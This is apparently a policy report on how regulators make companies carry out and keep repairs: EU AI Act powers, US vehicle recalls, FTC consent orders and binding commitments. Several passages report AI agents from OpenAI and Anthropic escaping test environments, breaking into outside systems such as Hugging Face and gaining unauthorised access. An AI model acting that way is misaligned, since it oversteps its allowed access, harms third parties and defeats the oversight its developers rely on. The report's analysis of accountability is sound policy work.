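The usual objection to tougher duties is that companies will hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. Wei and Heim find some support for this. Fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court cases. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would make promised repairs harder to check.

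The objection confuses the penalty for failing to report an incident with the penalty for the incident itself. SB 53 fines large developers that fail to report, which gives them a reason to do so. The risk that somebody will use the report to punish them for the incident discourages reporting. Since the maximum fine is $1 million, a large company might well decide that staying silent is cheaper than a lawsuit, especially if it expects nobody to find out. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover makes that choice much less attractive.

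The EU's Code of Practice is meant to reduce the second risk. Its signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission makes the same point about its reporting template, according to act legal. This helps a company that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies, because it can report without admitting wrongdoing. But if a report reveals that the company broke the law, these statements alone don't stop a regulator or claimant from using the facts.

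OpenAI's experience gives companies reasons both to disclose incidents and to hide them. The company publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in and notified the AI Office, but California still sued it four months later. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in law enforcement, and independent researchers later uncovered the RubyGems incident. Hiding an incident that involves someone else's computers is therefore a considerable risk, though incidents that stay inside the company are much easier to hide.

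Aviation offers stronger protection to people who report problems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work in the industry. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's staff remove identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, many about hazards that no other source had revealed.

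Protection alone doesn't explain that success. When the US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Removing names from reports, which can hide one pilot among thousands, would also do little to hide an AI company when only a handful could have trained the model in question.

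Aviation kept mandatory reports when it added voluntary ones, and airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator. AI law could likewise protect voluntary reports of near misses while requiring companies to report incidents that cause harm and make repairs afterward. GovAI recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Lawmakers could make that protection conditional on the repair, so that a company would lose it by reporting a flaw and promising to fix it but then doing nothing.

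## Regulators' orders to correct, withdraw or recall

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the developer of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market, and to fine it for refusing. By early December it had done neither. American road safety regulators have far more experience. They have got companies to recall driving software in millions of cars, and have then had to check whether the fix worked.

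### From a question to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its main powers over these models are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines).

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
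|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To assess whether the company is complying, or when its scientific panel needs the information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to its source code | If the information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) |
| 93 | Request a correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for measures that reduce risk |
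| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure |

A request under Article 91 must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If OpenAI falsely told the Commission in such an answer that its staff were following the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, it could be fined for that answer. The Commission could also request the alert records if it needed them to assess compliance with the Act. But even if OpenAI answered truthfully that staff were following the rule, it could drop the rule later.

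The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, because the company could otherwise patch only what they tried.

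Article 93(1) then provides for three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, the appointment of a representative
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

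The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in: assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. On this wording, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order a safety fix, even if the company has breached Article 55. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model's withdrawal, although a company would surely challenge a withdrawal ordered without one. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, which gives the company a reason to fix the problem but doesn't specify the repair.

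The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that fails to carry them out. Before doing so, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. This omission is unfortunate, because a single fine is better suited to punishing a late report than to keeping a safeguard in place for years.

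The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, so a company might argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act doesn't grant.

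The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective or if the company breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. But neither the regulation nor the four articles require anyone to check later that a measure is working, or specify how long it must last.

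### What the Commission has done about OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the Office. The Commission didn't disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

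On 11 September, the day researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen also reports that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German-language wiki. This makes it more likely that Hennis was right about that disputed report.

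By October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments they can't break out of.

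The Commission hasn't published what the voluntary documents lacked, but its later questions give some idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Uuk reports that by November it was also asking how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

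The question about changed practices is the most useful for follow-through, because the answers put the companies' repairs on record with a regulator. Unlike a voluntary exchange, a formal request lets the Commission fine a company for a misleading answer and gives it grounds to evaluate the model if the answers are still insufficient.

On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which is another way to start an evaluation.

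Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission was therefore still gathering information more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. OpenAI had chosen and announced its own safeguards within about five weeks, though regulators need time to establish the facts.

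A shortage of specialists may be slowing enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

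### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. Both sets of agents escaped during tests, and lawyers have argued that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether the Act applies at all to models that escape a test environment.

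That defence looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the more capable model in OpenAI's test, because OpenAI described only the more capable one as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release shouldn't cover it. OpenAI might reply that the version with reduced safeguards was a separate research model that it never offered to anyone.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. The agents reached the real world when they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers. But that exclusion seems meant for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. A court would have to decide whether an accidental escape turns an isolated test into real-world testing.

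Another argument comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. An exception for some purely internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This could bring a powerful model within the Act once the developer's own staff start using it for their work. The argument is weaker for a hacking test, because "putting into service" means first using a system for its intended purpose. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

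Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then focus on what the company did before the test, although the company's lawyers could still invoke the exemption. They might also object to the dates, since the break-in happened after the duties began to apply but a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

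OpenAI's most important promised repairs concern how it isolates and monitors models during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission may have no authority over the safeguards for an unreleased model. Ordering a withdrawal or recall wouldn't help much either, because it takes a product away from customers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't serving customers.

### High-risk systems

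National market surveillance authorities will order most fixes to high-risk systems. Orrick explains that they will use powers the EU already has for unsafe products. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. This is a more direct power to order repairs than the Commission has over general-purpose models.

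However, the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements under a timetable that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 (European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026)). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until December 2027, an authority that wants a company to fix a biased hiring tool will have to rely mostly on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

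### How American vehicle recalls work

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect for free. It must then send NHTSA quarterly reports on how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but it rarely has to, since most companies agree to one during the investigation.

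NHTSA can also open an inquiry, called a recall query, into whether a recall solved the problem. Any interested person can petition the agency to hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has met its duty to repair. If the manufacturer hasn't, NHTSA can order specific further action. As of 2025, civil penalties could reach about $139 million for a related series of violations.

For automated driving, the process often starts with a crash report. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Reportable crashes include those involving a death, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since June 2025 they have had five.

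### Cruise: a report with the worst part missing

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

That omission concealed the defect. Anyone reading the reports would have concluded that another driver caused the crash and that the robotaxi braked and stopped. The dangerous behaviour came afterwards, when the software failed to recognise that a person was under the car.

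| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announced a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
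| 14 November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that deferred prosecution |

The financial penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the reporting duties in NHTSA's order were still in force after the service they covered had ended.

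Suspending a permit is a powerful sanction because a regulator can do it within weeks, long before a court or agency has decided on a fine. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't require developers to hold a permit to release a general-purpose model, so regulators have no such permit to suspend.

### Tesla: a fix that drivers could reverse

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA was concerned that Tesla's safeguards didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. It eventually linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system.

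In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on when drivers could use Autopilot's steering feature. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the feature.

A little over four months later, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. It also noted that part of the fix required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The query was still open in October 2025.

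In a software recall, a high completion rate can hide an ineffective remedy. A garage has to replace faulty airbags one car at a time, so the number of repaired cars is a fairly good measure of progress. Tesla could send its update to almost every affected car over the internet, so its completion rate would look excellent whether or not drivers were paying more attention. NHTSA needed crash data and tests of updated cars to find out whether the remedy worked, and getting a definite answer took far longer than sending the update.

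### Waymo: violations after the update

Some robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, illegally drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one such incident.

The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. It believed its changes had improved the cars' behaviour and pointed out that nobody had been injured.

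In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported that it had updated all of them by 17 November. But the district kept recording violations, including some in January 2026. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own inquiry alongside NHTSA's.

The Austin school district discovered within weeks that Waymo's update hadn't solved the problem. Its school buses had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, so it could check the repair without Waymo's help, and it had a strong reason to do so. But the district couldn't make Waymo stop, and NHTSA, which had the legal power to do so, left the cars on the road while it investigated.

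### What AI regulators could borrow

| | American vehicle recalls | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What requires a fix | A safety defect | A requested measure, which for a systemic risk needs an evaluation first |
| Progress reports | Quarterly | None specified |
| Check on the remedy | A recall query, or a hearing that any interested person can request | The Commission may reopen a closed case |
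| Public record | NHTSA publishes the defect, the remedy and the number of vehicles | No general duty to publish requests or companies' replies |

The most important difference is probably what makes a repair mandatory. A carmaker must repair a defect once it finds one, even if no regulator has tested a car. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged weaknesses in its test environments, but that alone doesn't give the Commission the power to order a specific repair.

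Some of the vehicle system's advantages come from the product itself. NHTSA can buy a Tesla and drive it, and a camera can show whether a Waymo car stopped for a bus. Nobody outside OpenAI can watch its agents during a test unless the company or a regulator arranges access. Defects are also harder to define in a general-purpose model, since the ability to find security flaws is dangerous in one setting and useful in another.

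The EU's rules are stronger in some respects. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, and its maximum fine exceeds NHTSA's for a company with a turnover of more than about $5 billion. It could also introduce progress reports without a new law. Nothing in Article 91 limits it to asking once, so it could send OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions about their repairs every three months, for as long as it needed the answers to assess compliance. A company that had dropped a safeguard would then have to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

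## Consent orders, undertakings and commitments made binding

A regulator can negotiate a repair with a company and then make the terms binding, which is often quicker than winning a case. The usual American form is the consent order, in which a company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting fault. European authorities also use undertakings, which are formal promises to a regulator or court, and commitments, which a company offers and a regulator then makes compulsory. All of these can turn a company's promise into a duty, but some are much stronger than others, and a later government may not want to keep them.

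### From investigation to penalty

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used consent orders against technology companies for many years. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) describes the process, which usually runs like this:

1. Staff investigate. They can demand documents, testimony and written answers, and a court can enforce those demands.
2. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. A company that wants to settle signs a consent agreement and gives up its right to have a court review the order.
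3. The FTC publishes the agreement for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make the order final.
4. The company carries out the order, keeps records and reports to the FTC on its compliance.
5. If the company violates the order, the FTC can ask a federal court to impose a civil penalty for each violation. The court can also order the company to take specific steps.

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices but generally sets no fine for a first offence. A first case therefore tends to end in an order, and the company faces penalties only if it breaks that order. Exceptions include knowingly breaking one of the FTC's trade rules. In a 2014 article quoted by the IAPP (2017), privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found that the company paid nothing in most of the FTC's privacy cases.

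*Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025) sets the maximum penalty for violating a final order at $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such amounts every January, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Each day that a company continues to disobey an order counts as a separate offence, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A single breach that continues for a year would cost at most about $19.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the company deceived millions of users and the court counted each deception separately, the theoretical maximum would be many billions of dollars. The penalty for breaching an order about an internal safeguard would probably be nearer the lower figure. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts had been part of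 an FTC order, the FTC might count each day without the rule, or each alert that staff ignored, but it would have no large group of deceived customers to count.

An order can require more than the law already does. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, explain that most orders now contain "fencing-in" terms, which cover conduct beyond the original offence but related to it. The FTC could therefore require safeguards that no statute mentions, provided it first had a case under consumer protection law. The people harmed can complain about a breach, but they can't enforce the order in court, even if the FTC does nothing.

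### Facebook's two orders

Facebook's first order became final in August 2012. It prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme.

According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. The notice, which Facebook had only recently added, told users that apps used by their friends could also receive their information. Facebook continued to share that information after removing the notice. In April 2014 it publicly promised to stop letting app developers collect data about users' friends, but told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

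Without the 2012 order, the FTC might have responded to that broken promise with another order and no fine. Because the order already existed, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The sum equals today's maximum penalty for roughly 94,000 violations. Facebook had far more users than that, so the sum was negotiated rather than calculated from individual breaches.

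The new order, which lasts 20 years, gave more people inside and outside the company a reason to check on it:

- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can't dismiss its members by himself.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
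- An outside assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers assert, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must document it and its response, and send the record to the FTC within 30 days of discovery.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. One of the dissenters, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did nothing meaningful to change the financial incentives behind the violations.

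The order requires Facebook, now Meta, to get users' express consent before using facial recognition in a way that materially exceeds what it has told them. This term bears on the face recognition code that journalists found in the app for Meta's smart glasses, and it is a much firmer duty than Meta's 2021 promise to be public about its plans. But because the term refers to users' consent, it is less clear how it would protect a passerby who has no Meta account.

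In 2023 the FTC concluded that the second order hadn't worked well enough either. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, says the agency ordered Meta to show why the terms shouldn't change, alleging that Meta had failed to put an effective privacy programme in place. The FTC's proposed changes included a blanket ban on making money from young people's data and new limits on facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*.

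Meta argues that only the court that approved the settlement can change it. The FTC decided in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) that it had the authority to hold proceedings to modify the settlement. A judge initially dismissed Meta's challenge, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government was still defending the FTC's position in April 2026. In November, more than three years after the FTC proposed tougher terms, Meta's lawyer again told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

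### Rite Aid and a ban that outlived the shops

The FTC's best-known order on the use of AI concerns Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

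Rite Aid had already stopped using its facial recognition system, so the main purpose of the December 2023 settlement was to prevent the company from using it again. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops for five years. To use such a system after that, the company would have to test it first, monitor its accuracy and shut it down if the risks couldn't be controlled. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that held those images or algorithms to delete them too.

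An order like the one against Rite Aid avoids the weakness of IBM's letter to Congress, which left room to argue about what "general purpose" facial recognition meant. Rite Aid couldn't bring its system back under another name without risking a penalty.

The case fits the two-step pattern only partly. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 order on data security, and the FTC alleged that it had violated that order too. But the settlement contained no civil penalty, and the threat of one would have had little effect because the company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier and couldn't pay its existing creditors.

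Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in 2025 and closed its last shops that October, with more than three years of the ban left. The ban never applied to other retailers, which can still use facial recognition if they comply with the law in each state.

### Deleting a model, and proving it

In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, to destroy AI models because of how it had obtained the data used to build them. Everalbum had told users that it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and, for a time, couldn't be turned off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It used faces from customers' photos to develop recognition software that it sold to businesses.

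The order, which included no fine, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) from users who hadn't given express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data.

The company had to prove each deletion by sending the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it was complete. The deletion terms didn't require an outside engineer to search the company's servers or backups, although the FTC could investigate if it had reason to doubt the statement.

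A sworn statement is useful because it makes a particular person responsible for a particular claim. An executive who would allow a vague blog post might hesitate to sign a false statement to a federal agency. But it is hard for anyone else to confirm that every copy has been deleted. An engineer may have one on a laptop, or a customer may be running the old software on its own machines. Testing the company's current products could reveal that a model still recognises faces from the deleted photos, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out a copy in storage.

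Deletion has an advantage over most repairs because it is harder to reverse. A company can switch a safeguard off in an afternoon, so somebody has to keep checking that it is still on. If every copy of a model has been deleted, the company would have to collect the data and train the model again to get it back.

The burden on Everalbum seems to have been modest. It had shut down the Ever app in 2020 and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model, released that September, used no Ever users' data. The order may therefore have destroyed mostly software the company had already replaced. But deleting a general-purpose model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and would take a useful product away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A regulator would need a very strong case before asking for that, and might accept narrower measures instead.

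### An order undone after a year

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of detailed but false customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the whole order. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, this was the agency's first action under a part of President Trump's AI Action Plan that directs it to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

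The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal as well as a political reason for setting aside the Rytr order. The original complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of customers doing so. It also acknowledged that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had made similar objections when he voted against the original order in 2024.

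Those objections are serious, and the original case may well have been weak. But any consent order can be attacked in the same way. Settling spares both sides a trial, but it also means that no judge decides whether the company broke the law. Later commissioners can then look at the untested complaint, conclude that it never described a violation, and cancel the order.

The FTC could easily cancel its order against Rytr because it didn't need a judge's approval and nobody involved had a reason to defend the order. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commissioners set aside an administrative order if they believe the public interest requires it. They must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived that right. A court order offers more protection because a judge would have to agree to end it.

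The FTC relies on the same section in its dispute with Meta, where it wants to make an order stricter. A power to revise orders helps when technology changes or a safeguard fails, but it is just as useful to an administration that wants fewer safeguards.

On 15 May 2026, X also asked the FTC to cancel or modify a 2022 order against the company, as Budington (2026) recounts in *EFF and Allies*. The company, then called Twitter, had agreed to an earlier order in 2011 after security failures. It later asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and used them to target advertising. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted the second, stricter order. X says this order blocks its work on AI, but Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) points out that Grok already trains on American users' posts by default.

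Budington, of the digital rights group EFF, objects that a name change shouldn't free a company from its privacy duties. Three senators wrote in July that X hadn't "come close to showing" that the order was obsolete or unfair, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026).

### How long an order should last

The FTC's administrative orders normally last 20 years, under a policy it adopted in 1995. Orders that a federal court issues at the FTC's request have no automatic end date. In June 2026 Ferguson told staff to examine whether the 20-year default still makes sense, according to Swift and Vasant (2026). He thinks the default is inconsistent with the practice of other federal agencies. Some newer orders are already shorter. For example, the order the FTC proposed for the education technology company Illuminate would end after ten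 years, according to Inside Privacy.

Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend businesses in FTC cases, argue for limiting orders to five or ten years, or to a term that depends on the facts. They consider 20 years of record-keeping and reporting expensive and badly suited to fast-changing technology, and they say few companies have managed to get an order ended early. *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, a summary from their firm, Kelley Drye, adds that companies generally violate orders within the first few years.

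Even if that claim is true, it doesn't show that five years is enough. Facebook's alleged violations began within months of its 2012 order and went on for more than five years. A five-year order would have expired in August 2017, while the company was still sharing friends' data, and the FTC didn't settle the case until 2019. Twitter's misuse of phone numbers began about two years after its 2011 order, but the FTC didn't obtain a penalty until 2022. An agency can sometimes still punish violations from before an order expired, but it can't use the expired order against anything the company does afterwards.

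The case for ending particular provisions early is stronger. A requirement to test a specific model is pointless once nobody runs that model, but a ban on lying about safety tests would make sense for decades. Villafranco and deLorimier's ten-year proposal would let companies negotiate shorter periods for some provisions, and regulators could allow that without shortening the rest of the order.

No published study seems to measure how often companies breach orders about AI, or how often agencies punish them when they do. The nearest available figures, from Solove and Hartzog, cover privacy cases up to 2014. They show what companies paid, with penalties ranging from $1,000 to $35 million, but don't give a breach rate. Even a careful count would miss undiscovered breaches, and there have been too few AI orders for a rate to mean much.

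### Binding commitments in the European Union

The EU can make a company's own offer binding without first proving that the company broke the law. The clearest example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, particularly for children, and that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risk before launch. It opened formal proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

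At that point TikTok could have restarted the programme at any time. But on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission accepted two commitments from TikTok and made them binding. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that got round the withdrawal.

The second commitment matters most for follow-through. TikTok can't evade it by renaming the scheme, though it might still argue about whether a future scheme resembles the old one closely enough. The commitment is also easy to check, since any European user would see a new rewards programme in the app. If TikTok breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover without first proving that the rewards harm anyone. The DSA also allows daily penalties until a company complies.

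Article 93(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over the most capable general-purpose models. Before requesting a correction or withdrawal, the AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

This could suit OpenAI's August safeguards very well. OpenAI has already written down what it intends to do, including the monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule. If it offered those terms and the Commission accepted them, OpenAI could no longer withdraw them by publishing a new blog post. In return, the Commission would close that part of the case. The dispute over whether the Act covers models under test might make a deal more attractive to both sides, since neither could be confident of winning in court.

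The AI Act is vaguer than the DSA about what happens when a company breaks a binding commitment. The DSA lists this as a reason for a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lists ignoring a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention breaking a commitment that the company offered. The Commission might argue that an accepted commitment amounts to a requested measure, but a company would surely dispute that. The Commission could still reopen the case, then request the measure or fine the company for the underlying violation, but that would take longer than fining it for the broken commitment. It could avoid some of the argument by also formally requesting the measures that the company offers, though the company might then be less willing to offer them.

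By early December the Commission hadn't announced any binding commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Grok: one undertaking and many investigations

In 2024 X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates X because its European base is in Dublin, went to the Irish High Court that August to stop it. X then undertook to suspend its use of personal data from EU users' public posts dated between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September the court struck out the case after X agreed to keep to those terms permanently.

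An undertaking to a court can be much stronger than a promise to a regulator, because breaking it is normally punishable as contempt, like disobeying an injunction. X might argue that breaking a promise it made to settle the case could no longer be punished as contempt once the case ended, but the regulator could at least return to court with a written, permanent agreement.

The undertaking's main weakness was its narrow scope. It covered only posts from one period of less than three months, not Grok's training in general, and X didn't publicly agree to delete any model. In April 2025 the same regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Even if X fully kept its 2024 promise, the regulator could still examine whether the rest of the training was lawful.

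Grok's sexualised images brought in many more authorities in early 2026. Journalists' tests had found that X's new limits often failed, so regulators had good reason not to rely on its announcement. What they did had very different legal effects:

- **The European Commission** told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened a DSA investigation on 26 January. It can impose interim measures, issue fines or accept binding commitments as it did with TikTok.
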